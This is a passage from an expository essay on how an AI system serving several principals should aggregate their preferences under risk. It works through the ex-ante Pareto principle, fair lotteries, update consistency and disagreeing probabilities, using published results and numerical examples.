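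Comparing principals by hours of computing time instead of utility brings a related difficulty. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2020) shows that dominance can conflict with respect for preferences even when we are only judging how well off individuals are. Suppose we count two people with the same hours as equally well off, whatever their attitudes to risk. Whenever Ann and Bob face the same gamble over hours, they are equally well off in every state, so by dominance they are equally well off with the gamble. But Ann may be indifferent between two gambles while Bob, who is more cautious, prefers one of them. If we respect their preferences, Bob is better off with that gamble than with the other, while Ann is equally well off with either. Ann and Bob therefore cannot be equally well off under both gambles.

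### The full-information argument

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) attacks the ex-ante Pareto principle more directly. It begins with the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 recommendation against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. The Task Force judged that the expected harms of screening modestly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. But routine screening would have greatly helped some of the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be the worst off.

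Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa gives them one of two medicines. The first leaves both with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8 to each. The second gives one child full sight, worth 1, and leaves the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65. Each child is equally likely to get full sight from the second medicine, so its expected value is 0.825 for each.

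They assume that Teresa cares about inequality and would choose the first medicine if she knew which child would lose from the second. If she could find out at no cost, she ought to do so, and she would then choose the first medicine whatever she learned. She can work this out without learning which child would lose. The children's guardians may both favor the second medicine, but only because neither knows which child will lose. That child's guardian would object if fully informed.

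Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that if we know we would rightly rank two options the same way in every state, we should rank them that way now. They extend this to cases where we would prefer one option in some states and be indifferent in the others. Suppose the second medicine gives the children utilities of 1 and 0.65 in one state and 0.8 each in the other. Teresa should still choose the first medicine, because she could regret only the second. Fleurbaey had earlier found this stronger form of dominance much less compelling, because the state that occurs may be one in which the options tie.

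The argument does not apply to a gamble that concerns only Adam. With full information, Teresa would choose the gamble if Adam were going to win and the certain 0.8 if he were going to lose. She cannot tell in advance which she would choose, so she may follow his expected utility. The same applies when everyone wins or loses together.

The argument also depends on Teresa's aversion to inequality. Someone who maximises total utility prefers 1 and 0.65 (a total of 1.65) to 0.8 each (a total of 1.6), and would choose the second medicine with or without full information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve therefore give a reason to abandon the ex-ante Pareto principle instead of dominance only to people who are already egalitarians.

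One reply is that if Adam and Bill were adults who knew the odds, overriding their shared preference might seem to disrespect their autonomy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that the preference rests on incomplete information, and that Teresa would not be interfering with any choice the two had a right to make, since the medicine is hers.

They concede that if Adam and Bill had each appointed Teresa as their agent to pursue their expected interests, she might well have good reason to do what both wanted. But they think the Task Force is more than such an agent, because public officials also have a duty of distributive justice. They imagine moving resources from other services to make screening less burdensome. This would give each woman lower expected utility than no routine screening, but it would prevent many early deaths, and they think the Task Force could have reason to choose it.

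Their concession matters for Ann and Bob because they appointed the assistant and own its cluster time, which makes it more like their agent than like Teresa. The full-information argument is therefore weaker for a private assistant than for an AI system that distributes public resources.

### How descriptions change expected utility

Another reply is that the ex-ante Pareto principle is not properly defined. Mahtani points out in *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that a person's expected utility can depend on how the decision-maker describes that person. In her example, a doctor has one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose is worth 10, half a dose 4 and no dose 0. The doctor knows that a Ms Smith has arrived first and that a Ms Jones is late, but not which of them is Alice.

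If the first patient to arrive gets the whole dose, Alice and Belinda each have an expected utility of 5, which is better for both than the 4 each would get from splitting it. But the same two patients are also Ms Smith and Ms Jones, and Ms Smith then gets 10 while Ms Jones gets 0, so Ms Jones would do better from the split. The Pareto principle therefore favors giving out the whole dose when the patients are identified by first name, but not when they are identified by surname.

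Ann and Bob can also be described as "the winner of the toss" and "the loser". Under option A, the winner expects 4 and the loser 0, so A is no longer better than the split for both. Mahtani argues that we cannot dismiss such descriptions as artificial, since we could give the winner a proper name and might even know more about the winner than about Ann.

She considers two ways to repair the principle. The first is to call an option Pareto-superior if it is better under at least one set of descriptions, which makes the principle almost equivalent to maximising total utility. Suppose we toss a second, unrelated coin, and let "the first person" mean Ann if it lands heads and Bob if it lands tails, with "the second person" meaning the other one. Each person under these descriptions is equally likely to be Ann or Bob, so each expects the average utility, and an option with a higher total is better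 for both.

Mahtani prefers to count an option as Pareto-superior only if it is better under every set of descriptions. The toss is then no longer Pareto-superior to the split, so ex-post maximin can choose the split over the toss without violating the repaired principle. Option C is still Pareto-superior to the split, because Ann and Bob have identical utilities in each state and the descriptions make no difference.

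The repair also weakens the case for the subgroup condition. In Mahtani's example, Neil has 15 for certain, while Martha can have either 4 for certain or a gamble that gives her 9 in the first of two equally likely states and 0 in the second. The gamble seems better for Martha and neutral for Neil. But someone who fits the description "Neil in the first state, Martha in the second" expects 7.5 if Martha gambles and 9.5 if she does not. The gamble is therefore not better under every description, so the repaired principle does not require it.

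A defender of the ordinary principle could answer that Ann and Bob appointed the assistant under their own names, and that nobody appointed "the winner". That answer is reasonable for an agent, but it fits less well with the usual defence of the principle, which appeals to concern for each person's prospects, because the winner and the loser are also people with prospects.

### Fair lotteries

Dominance has its own difficulty, which comes from Diamond's (1967) objection to Harsanyi in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. Suppose the assistant cannot split the night, and must either give it to Ann or toss a coin between her and Bob. Equal-weight sums and ex-post leximin rank these options equally, because one person gets 4 and the other 0 in every case. Diamond thinks the toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance. But if giving Ann the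 night is exactly as good as giving it to Bob, weak dominance requires the toss to be exactly as good too.

Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for ex ante fairness in ex post welfare assessment*, contrast Diamond's criticism with one they attribute to Broome, that a risk in which Ann and Bob win or lose together should rank above one in which one wins and the other loses. Diamond's criticism concerns equality before the coin lands, and Broome's concerns equality afterwards. The simple rules capture at most one of these criticisms.

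| | Give Ann the night | Option A, toss for it | Option C, both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ex-ante maximin | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ex-post maximin | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Broome counts unfairness as part of the result, which makes the toss better than the outright gift in every state, so dominance favors the toss. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note that this leaves open why lotteries are fair. On one view, a lottery only prevents favoritism. A coin would stop an assistant from favoring Ann every time because her name is first on its list, but an assistant already known to be impartial would not need one. On another view, an equal chance is itself a share of something valuable, and it makes the final inequality less unfair even to the person who loses.

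If the second view is right, the full-information argument no longer settles the choice between the toss and the split. The assistant has to compare half a night each with a whole night for one person and nothing for the other, who had an equal chance of winning. It can make that comparison before the toss, so neither choice need violate dominance.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, agree that results need a fuller description, but point out that Broome's answer does not specify what to include or show that it will avoid contradictions. They suggest that people may value chances in their own right. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, which is worth 1 to either of them, and an even chance of getting it is worth 0.6. A lottery is then worth 1.2 in total, while giving the kidney to one patient outright is worth 1. This explains Diamond's judgement without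 any special concern for equality, but it abandons the assumption that an even chance of the kidney is worth exactly half as much as the kidney itself.

Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, keep the original utilities but let the evaluation of a result depend on what might have happened. In one of their examples, a person's position in state $s$ depends on

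$$\lambda\,u_i(x,s)+(1-\lambda)\,U_i(x),$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. With $\lambda$ at one-half, the loser of the toss has an adjusted figure of 1, because an expected utility of 2 partly makes up for getting 0. If Ann gets the night outright, Bob's figure is 0.

Applying ex-post maximin to these adjusted figures gives 0 for the outright gift, 1 for the toss and 2 for option C, which satisfies both criticisms. The split scores 1.5, so it still beats the toss. If $\lambda$ were 0.2, the loser's figure would rise to 1.6 and the assistant would toss the coin instead of splitting. Designers would therefore have to decide how much a lost chance compensates someone.

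This approach still conflicts with the Pareto principle. Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that, under several further conditions including anonymity, an objective cannot respect dominance, ignore unaffected people who face no risk, follow expected utility when everyone fares equally, and give priority to the worst-off in each state all at once. Maximin with the adjusted figures does not ignore unaffected people. If $\lambda$ is one-half and Bob is certain to get 2, it still rejects a gamble that gives Ann an even chance of 4.05 or 0.05, although she expects more from the gamble and it does not affect Bob.

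## Whether the rule keeps to its plan when information arrives

Ex-ante maximin violates update consistency if the assistant can still change the booking after the coin lands. The rule recommends the toss beforehand, but once Ann or Bob has lost, it recommends ignoring the result and splitting the night.

Ann and Bob therefore always end up with half the night each, which is worth 1.5 to each of them, although a plan worth 2 to each was available. If they know how the assistant works, they know in advance that the toss won't affect the outcome.

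Partial information can be enough to make the rule switch plans. Suppose the assistant hasn't seen the coin land but learns that it is biased toward heads. If Bob's chance of winning is below 0.375, he expects less than 1.5 from the toss, and the rule switches to the split. The Nash product, with a fallback of 0, has the same fault. It ranks A above B by 4 to 2.25 before the toss, and B above A by 2.25 to 0 afterwards.

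The equal-weight sum and ex-post maximin never reverse in this way, because both give a plan a score in each state and then average the scores. If the assistant is going to receive one of several messages $m$, the score of a plan $x$ is

$$\sum_m p(m)\,V(x \mid m),$$

where $V(x \mid m)$ is the average score over the states that are still possible after $m$. If switching to another option after some message would raise $V$, then writing that switch into the plan would have raised the total beforehand, and the original plan was not the best one. The argument covers every rule that takes the expected value of a score for each state, including the ex-post generalised Gini rules. It doesn't cover ex-ante maximin, which averages first and then takes the lowest figure.

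Update consistency concerns whole plans, so a single step may still look bad by itself. In *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, Kulkarni and Neth (2020) study a system whose choices affect what people later want. They point out that maximising the long-run sum of utilities can mean choosing an option that everyone likes less at the time, if it probably leads to something better. For example, Ann and Bob's assistant might leave the cluster idle for a night of maintenance. The idle night was part of the plan from the start, so the assistant is not reversing its plan.

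### Two kinds of consistency

Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, show that the sum and maximin share four conditions and differ in a fifth, which concerns uncertainty. They consider rules that take a *profile*, meaning a table of every principal's utility for every option, and select one or more options from it. The shared conditions are:

- *nonemptiness*: the rule always selects something;
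- *anonymity*: if the principals exchange utility functions, the selection stays the same;
- *unanimity*: if some options are at least as good as all the others for every principal, the rule selects only from those options;
- *continuity*: if the rule selects an option in every one of a series of profiles that approach a limit, it also selects that option at the limit.

In their example, two researchers who meet in Oxford can work in a laboratory or a café, and their utilities depend on the weather. Suppose the rule selects the laboratory in the profile for sun and again in the profile for rain. It seems that it should also select the laboratory before anyone knows the weather. But the rule needs a single profile to work on, and there is more than one way to combine the two:

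- *Objective Expected Consistency* uses each principal's expected utility for each option, with the same probabilities for everyone. If the rule selects an option in both original profiles, it must select it in this one too, whatever the probabilities.
- *Minimum Consistency* uses the lower of each principal's two utilities for each option, and otherwise makes the same demand.

The four shared conditions and Objective Expected Consistency hold together only for the equal-weight sum. With Minimum Consistency instead, they hold only for maximin.

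The two proofs have the same structure. Suppose the rule selects option $x$ for Ann and Bob. By anonymity, it also selects $x$ after they exchange utility functions. Now combine the original profile and the exchanged one with probability ½ each. In the combined profile, Ann and Bob both have a utility of

$$\frac{u_A(x)+u_B(x)}{2}$$

for $x$, and the corresponding average for every other option. Objective Expected Consistency requires the rule to select $x$ here as well. But Ann and Bob now agree about everything, so unanimity allows $x$ only if no other option has a higher average. The rule can therefore select only options with the highest sum. With $n$ principals, we pass the utility functions around in a circle, which produces $n$ profiles, and average all of them.

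For maximin, we give both principals the lower of their two utilities for $x$, $\min(u_A(x),u_B(x))$, instead of the average. Unanimity then allows $x$ only if no other option has a higher minimum.

We still need to show that the rule selects every option that ties for the highest score. If $x$ is one of them, raising everyone's utility for $x$ by a small amount gives $x$ alone the highest score, so by nonemptiness the rule must select it. As this amount shrinks to zero, continuity implies that the rule selects $x$ in the original profile too.

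In the coin example, each rule violates the other's condition. The figures for each option are Ann's utility and then Bob's.

| Profile | Option A | Option B | Sum selects | Maximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 4, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | A | B |
| Tails | 0, 4 | 1.5, 1.5 | A | B |
| Expected utilities | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | A | A |
| Lower of the two utilities | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | B | B |

Maximin selects A before the coin is flipped, when it compares the principals' expected utilities, but switches to B whether the coin lands heads or tails. The sum also reverses if it is applied before the flip to each principal's lower utility across the two results, since it then selects B but switches to A after either result.

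Minimum Consistency is a strange requirement for a fair coin, because it treats the toss as worth 0 to both principals, although one of them always wins and each values the toss at 2. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos intend it for people who have no idea of the probabilities and consider only the worst case, as under Wald's rule. For such people, maximin gives the same result whether we take the minimum over principals or over states first. For people who maximise expected utility, the sum also gives the same result in either order. Ex-ante maximin combines an average over states with a minimum over principals, and its result can depend on which we take first.

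Objective Expected Consistency is also a substantial assumption, because it requires the rule to work from expected utilities alone. Ex-post maximin doesn't meet this requirement, so the theorem does not count against it. A supporter of ex-post maximin can say that the expected utilities of 2 and 2 leave out the important fact that somebody is certain to get nothing.

Leximin doesn't fit either theorem. Suppose $x$ gives Ann and Bob utilities of (1, 5) in one profile and (5, 1) in another, while $y$ gives them (4, 1) in both. Leximin selects $x$ in each profile. But if we take each person's lower utility across the two profiles, $x$ gives (1, 1) and $y$ gives (4, 1), so leximin selects $y$. Consistency also doesn't make a rule attractive. A rule that always does what Ann likes best satisfies both consistency conditions and fails only anonymity.

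Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos also consider principals who disagree about the odds. Suppose one plan gives the whole night to Ann if it rains and to Bob if it stays dry, and another plan does the reverse. A change in the weather only swaps Ann's and Bob's preferences, so by anonymity the rule makes the same selection, one plan or both, in either weather. If Ann thinks the chance of rain is 75% and Bob thinks it is 25%, each expects 3 from the first plan and 1 from the second, so unanimity allows only the first. If they exchange beliefs, unanimity allows only the second. But a rule that kept its selection whatever the principals believed would have to select the same plan in both cases. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos conclude that no rule can meet this stronger consistency condition along with nonemptiness, anonymity and unanimity. Their argument for the sum therefore depends on shared probabilities.

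### Choosing early or late

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, examines how the timing of a decision affects what each principal can expect. Let $S$ be the set of utility pairs that Ann and Bob could get in one situation and $T$ the set in another, and let $F(S)$ and $F(T)$ be the pairs that the rule selects. Both sets are convex and *comprehensive*, which means that one can always lower either person's utility.

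Suppose situation $S$ will arise with probability $q$ and $T$ otherwise. If the assistant waits to see which one arises, the principals expect $qF(S)+(1-q)F(T)$. If it makes a plan beforehand, it chooses from the set of all expected utilities that such plans can produce, written $qS+(1-q)T$. The *linearity* condition says that the time of choice makes no difference:

$$F(qS+(1-q)T)=qF(S)+(1-q)F(T).$$

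The *concavity* condition replaces the equals sign with $\ge$ for every principal, so none of them expects less from an early choice than from a late one.

Myerson proves that a rule that is linear and Pareto optimal must be utilitarian, meaning it selects the option with the highest weighted sum. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy concavity, Pareto optimality and the condition that removing unselected options does not change the choice. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) later adds that, for two people, a rule meets the linearity condition exactly when it is utilitarian and breaks ties in an egalitarian way.

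In the coin example, the situations are heads and tails. Maximin gives each principal 1.5 if the assistant chooses late and an expected 2 if it chooses early, so it fails linearity here but satisfies concavity. Under the equal-weight sum, each principal expects 2 either way.

This makes the reversal easier to defend, since Ann and Bob both want the assistant to decide early. But the result depends on a severe form of equality. Suppose the assistant has an even chance of getting either the usual cluster to allocate or a machine with only one possible use, worth 10 to Ann and 1 to Bob. The table compares two ways of applying maximin.

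| | Ann expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Choose late, toss for the cluster | 6 | 1.5 |
| Choose early, promise Bob the cluster | 5 | 2.5 |

The early plan has the higher minimum, but it gives Ann 1 less than waiting would, so she would prefer the assistant to wait. Leximin and the Nash product also select the early plan, so the principals would disagree about timing under those rules too. An egalitarian rule in Myerson's sense avoids this disagreement only by keeping utilities equal. It would limit Ann to 1 when the other machine arrives, so each principal would get 1.5 from a late choice and 2.5 from an early one. Such a rule is Pareto-optimal only in the weak sense that no alternative is better for everyone.

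### Following a plan fixed in advance

The simplest fix is to commit the assistant to its original plan, for example by having the booking system assign the night automatically when the coin lands. Ann and Bob then each expect 2, and both would have agreed to this. Without a way to commit, an assistant that foresees the reversal might as well split the night at once, so commitment is worth 0.5 to each of them.

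Scott Garrabrant, who defends ranking options by the geometric mean, uses the same idea to answer the charge that anyone who does so can be exploited. In his example, a couple would choose Boston over Atlanta if those were their only options, because he prefers Boston more strongly than she prefers Atlanta. But there is an 80% chance that he will get a job in California, which would suit him very well and suit her about as well as Boston. They decide to move to Atlanta if the job falls through. A numerical example shows how this can happen under the product, which ranks options the same way as the geometric mean.

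| | Her utility | His utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| California | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 1.4 | 8.2 | 11.48 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

These choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that mixing each of two prospects with the same third one should not change which is preferred. Suppose the job falls through and somebody offers to exchange Atlanta for Boston for a small fee. A couple who recalculated from scratch would accept, and so would pay for a policy they could have had for free.

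Garrabrant replies that this couple would refuse. They chose the policy because it was fair across all the possibilities, and the partner who preferred California accepts Atlanta because he had a good chance of getting California. Garrabrant thinks they can act this way even if they never considered losing the job offer, by following the policy they would have chosen if they had considered it.

This answers the charge of exploitation, because people who never depart from their policy never pay to change it. But it doesn't show that they should keep to it. Their own rule ranks Boston above Atlanta when they consider only what can still happen, so if they refuse to switch, they are treating a chance of California that they have already lost as a reason to live in Atlanta. The example also assumes that he can't compensate her for moving to Boston. If he could, they might both prefer to move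 there.

Commitment is harder when a plan covers months instead of one toss. A good plan specifies what to do if Ann's job is cancelled or a second machine becomes available, but nobody can list every such event. When something unlisted happens, the assistant has to work out what it would have planned for it, and the answer depends on how early it imagines making the plan.

### An objective that remembers past chances

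Commitment leaves the assistant carrying out a result that its objective no longer favors. The alternative is to change the objective so that it still favors the result. Epstein and Segal (1992) develop this idea in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, in response to a well-known objection to fair lotteries. The objection is that if tossing a coin is better than giving Ann the night, then tossing it again after she wins should also be better than giving her the night, so the assistant would keep tossing forever.

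Epstein and Segal keep Harsanyi's assumption that the principals maximise expected utility but drop it for the objective. Besides continuity and the strong Pareto principle, they impose two conditions on pairs of equally good prospects:

- it makes no difference whether a lottery gives the first prospect probability $\alpha$ and the second $1-\alpha$, or the reverse;
- if one principal prefers the first prospect and another prefers the second, a fair coin toss between them is better than either.

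The objective must then be a quadratic function of the principals' expected utilities. For Ann and Bob, one example is

$$k\,(U_A^2+U_B^2)+2U_AU_B,$$

with $k$ at least 0 and below 1, and utilities that are always positive. At $k=0$ this gives the same ranking as the product of their utilities, and as $k$ approaches 1 it approaches the ranking of the equal-weight sum.

Their answer to the objection is that Ann and Bob no longer have equal claims once the coin has landed, because both have already had their chance. The objective should take account of this by including the branch of the lottery that did not occur. If that branch had probability $\alpha$ and would have given principal $i$ a utility of $f_i$, the assistant applies its original objective to

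$$\alpha f_i+(1-\alpha)\,U_i,$$

where $U_i$ is what the principal can expect now.

The method works for ex-ante maximin as well. Suppose the coin has landed heads. On tails, Ann would have got 0 and Bob 4.

| After heads | Ann and Bob now | With the lost branch included | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the result stand | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| Toss again | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 1 |
| Split the night | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.75, 2.75 | 0.75 |

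The assistant lets the result stand, and has no reason to toss again.

Epstein and Segal give an example in which two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and both units are worth 3. If the objective is the product of their utilities, the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7. Suppose person 1 wins the health. The plan now gives them utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24, while giving all the money to person 2 would produce 10 and 3, with a product of 30. An objective without memory takes the winner's money away. With memory, the objective becomes

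$$u_1u_2+12u_1+2u_2,$$

which scores the original plan at 172 and the alternative at 156. Person 1 now has a larger weight because person 1 would have had so little if the coin had landed the other way.

Memory produces the same behavior as commitment because Epstein and Segal define the later ranking to agree with the earlier one. It also has a similar weakness, because somebody has to decide when the memory begins. Harsanyi objected to fair lotteries, arguing that nature has already held one by distributing talents and circumstances at random. Epstein and Segal reply that if nature's lottery counts, people's claims may no longer be equal and another lottery may be unnecessary, but their theory doesn't specify when the memory should begin.

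When the memory begins can change what the assistant should do. Suppose Ann and Bob's employer assigned their projects by lot, and Ann got the one that needs the cluster more. If the memory begins before that assignment, Bob has already had his chance at the better project, and the assistant may not need to make up for his smaller prospects. If it begins tonight, the assistant should take those prospects into account. Two assistants with the same options and the same principals could therefore act differently because of lotteries that ended long ago, and each would need a record of odds that have no other use.

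Neither commitment nor memory removes the violation of dominance. Fleurbaey mentions Epstein and Segal's reply, but his climate example would also be a problem for their objective, because expected utilities do not fall in that example.

Ex-post maximin avoids both problems because it recommends the split from the start. Ann and Bob then get 1.5 each, the same as they would get from an ex-ante maximin assistant that kept recalculating. But ex-post maximin violates the ex-ante Pareto principle, and the principals lose most where commitment is easy, because they could then have had a plan worth 2 to each of them.

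### Cautious choice among experts' forecasts

Maxmin expected utility, which scores each option by the forecast under which it does worst, has a similar problem. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) describe a government that consults a group of climate scientists. If all the scientists rank one policy higher, the government chooses it. Otherwise, it uses maxmin expected utility.

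In their example, the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide may be low, medium or high. The experts agree that the probability of low sensitivity is 1/3, but their forecasts divide the other 2/3 between medium and high in every possible way. The table gives the utility of three policies.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy F | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Policy G | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Policy H | 10 | 0 | 0 |

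F's lowest expected utility is 3.33, under the forecast that rules out high sensitivity. G's expected utility is 6.67 under every forecast, so the government chooses G over F.

Now suppose the government will learn whether sensitivity is high before it has to act. If sensitivity is high, F and G are equally good. If it is not, the experts' updated probabilities of low sensitivity range from 1/3 to 1. The lowest expected utility is then 3.33 for F and 0 for G, so the government switches from G to F. When it chose G, it could have foreseen that it would never prefer G after learning this and might prefer F.

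Bastianello and colleagues repair the rule by adding forecasts. They combine any expert's probabilities for the news with an updated forecast for each piece of news, which can come from a different expert. The larger set of forecasts is called *rectangular*. With this set, F's lowest expected utility is still 3.33 but G's falls to 0, so the government chooses F from the start and never changes its mind.

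Some of the added forecasts would be unacceptable to every expert. One gives low sensitivity a probability of 1/9 and another makes it certain, although all the experts agree on 1/3. Every expert expects 6.67 from G and 3.33 from H. With the added forecasts, the lowest expected values are 0 for G and 1.11 for H, so the government chooses H even though all its original experts favor G. Ex-post maximin is also consistent, but it similarly overrides Ann's and Bob's shared preference for the toss.

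Bastianello and colleagues accept this result because they think the prospect of the news makes the choice more uncertain. They also quote an opposing view from Paolo Ghirardato and colleagues, who would require consistency only in comparisons unaffected by disagreement about the odds. The government could instead follow a single expert, which would avoid both the reversal and the invented forecasts, but there is no objective way to pick the best one.

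### When the principals know different things

Ann, Bob and the assistant have so far learned the same facts at the same time. If each principal has private information, they may rank the options on different evidence, and it is less clear what the Pareto principle should require.

Nehring (2004), in *The veil of public ignorance*, considers a group that has agreed to maximise total utility whenever everyone knows all the facts, and asks how it should choose when members have private information. His conditions rely on *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. De Clippel (2010), in *Comment on “The Veil of Public Ignorance”*, states them as follows:

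- if it is common knowledge that one option's result has the higher total utility in the true state, the group must prefer that option;
- if it is common knowledge that every member prefers one option, given what that member knows, the group must prefer it.

Nehring proves that the conditions are compatible only if the members have a *common prior*, a single probability distribution that yields each member's beliefs when updated on that member's private information. If they have one, the group must maximise the sum of the members' expected utilities under that prior.

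Nehring assumes that the group has already agreed to use the sum when there is no uncertainty. Chambers and Hayashi (2014), in *Preference Aggregation With Incomplete Information*, do without that assumption. They combine a monotonicity condition, similar to dominance, with a Pareto principle that applies only when the principals' unanimity is common knowledge. Together, these conditions imply a common prior and a utilitarian objective, both before and after information arrives.

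Limiting the Pareto principle to common knowledge doesn't let an egalitarian avoid Harsanyi's conclusion. De Clippel shows that Nehring's approach leads to a contradiction if we replace the sum with an objective that always counts narrowing the gap between two people as an improvement. The contradiction arises whenever two principals are both unable to tell the same two states apart, and it can arise even when only one principal is uncertain. In the following example, adapted from de Clippel's, Ann has seen a fair coin land and Bob has not.

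| | Ann, heads | Bob, heads | Ann, tails | Bob, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option W | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Option X | 4 | 100 | 50 | 4 |
| Option Y | 3 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| Option Z | 50 | 3 | 50 | 49 |

Maximin ranks W above X in both states, because the lowest utility is 5 under W and 4 under X. It ranks Y and Z equally in each state, because both have a lowest utility of 3 on heads and 49 on tails. But both principals prefer X to Y, since Ann gets 1 more in either state and Bob expects 52 instead of 50. Both also prefer Z to W, since Ann gets 50 instead of 5 and Bob expects 26 instead of 5. If the objective follows maximin within each state and respects these shared preferences, its ranking is circular, with W above X, X above Y, Y equal to Z, and Z above W.

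Designers who accept both kinds of condition therefore have to use a weighted sum. Supporters of ex-post maximin have less reason to be troubled, because their rule already overrides Ann's and Bob's preference for the original coin toss, which is also common knowledge. They do lose a possible compromise. De Clippel prefers to develop an egalitarian rule for principals with private information. Such a rule may conflict with egalitarian judgements of the final results, as ex-ante maximin does.

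The Pareto principle is also open to doubt here for a reason unrelated to equality. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses what Mongin and Pivato call "complementary ignorance", in which people agree only because each of them lacks what another knows. Suppose Ann and Bob can split the night or, as in option C, give it up and ask for a larger machine. The larger machine is equally likely to be idle, lightly used or fully booked, and the request succeeds unless the machine is fully booked. Ann has learned only that it isn't idle, and Bob only that it isn't lightly used. Each therefore thinks the request has an even chance of success and expects 2 from it, compared with 1.5 from the split.

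Both principals favor the request, and this is common knowledge because each would favor it whatever the true state of the machine. But their combined information shows that the machine is fully booked, so the request would leave both with nothing. An assistant that hears from both can work this out, and the sum and both forms of maximin then recommend the split. If confidentiality prevents the assistant from using what they told it, it gives the request a two-thirds chance of success, and all three rules recommend making it.

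## When the principals disagree about the facts

Most results so far use one set of probabilities for everyone. But principals often disagree about the facts as well as what they want. Two firms that share a delivery planner may forecast different fuel prices, and each will judge the planner's policy by its own forecast.

### Why Harsanyi's theorem needs shared probabilities

Suppose Ann is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow, and Bob is 90% sure that it will stay dry. They still agree about the odds of a fair coin toss, so Harsanyi's theorem applies to lotteries of that kind and makes their assistant's utility for definite results a weighted sum of theirs. The assistant also needs a probability of rain. Consider two choices:

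- Ann can have 2 for certain, or 4 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Bob's utility is the same either way.
- Bob can have 2 for certain, or 4 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Ann's utility is the same either way.

Ann expects 3.6 from her gamble. Under the strong Pareto principle the assistant must prefer it too, so it must consider rain more likely than not. Bob also expects 3.6 from his gamble, so the assistant must consider dry weather more likely than not. No probability of rain satisfies both requirements.

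The assistant could give Bob a weight of zero and adopt Ann's probabilities. This satisfies the weaker ex-ante Pareto principle but ignores Bob's preferences.

Hylland and Zeckhauser proved an early general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (1979). They considered procedures that derive the group's probabilities from the members' probabilities alone, and its values from their values alone. If such a procedure respects agreement about probabilities and always leads to Pareto-optimal choices, the group's probabilities must be those of a single member.

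Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, requires only that the objective maximise expected utility under some set of probabilities. Apart from special cases, an objective that also satisfies the ex-ante Pareto principle must copy one principal's probabilities or utilities, which makes that principal a dictator. No objective can satisfy both this requirement and the strong Pareto principle.

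The problem disappears if the principals share either their probabilities or their utilities. Two engineers who want a machine repaired but disagree about what is wrong with it could accept an objective that averages their probabilities. In other cases, designers have to give up the usual form of expected utility or part of the Pareto principle.

### A bet on the color of a cake

Critch and Russell keep the Pareto principle. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

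One policy is to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect $0.9 \times 30 = 27$ from this bet, but only 20 from splitting the cake. The bet appeals to them only because they disagree. If they both thought the colors equally likely, it would be worth 15 to each and they would rather split.

No fixed weights lead the robot to carry out this bet once it has seen the cake. Let Alice's weight be $r$ and Bob's $1-r$. Giving Alice the cake scores $30r$, giving it to Bob scores $30(1-r)$, and splitting it scores 20. The color appears nowhere in these scores:

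- if $r$ is above 2/3, Alice always gets the whole cake;
- if $r$ is below 1/3, Bob always does;
- if $r$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits it.

At exactly 2/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it to Alice. The robot could use the color to break the tie, but Bob would never get more than half, so he would expect at most 20. At 1/3, Alice would likewise expect at most 20. Whatever the weights, at least one of them expects at most 20 instead of 27.

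### How the weights shift

The Polytope Lemma still applies when principals disagree, provided that each principal's expected utility uses that principal's own probabilities. A Pareto-optimal policy $x$ therefore maximises $w_AU_A(x)+w_BU_B(x)$ for some weights. Let $p_A(o)$ and $p_B(o)$ be the probabilities that Alice and Bob give to an observation $o$, such as a red cake. We can then write the total as

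$$\sum_o \Bigl[w_A\,p_A(o)\,U_A(x\mid o)+w_B\,p_B(o)\,U_B(x\mid o)\Bigr].$$

A policy can specify a different action for each observation, so maximising each bracket separately maximises the total. After observing $o$, the robot must therefore multiply each principal's weight by the probability that principal assigned to $o$, and keep using each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal.

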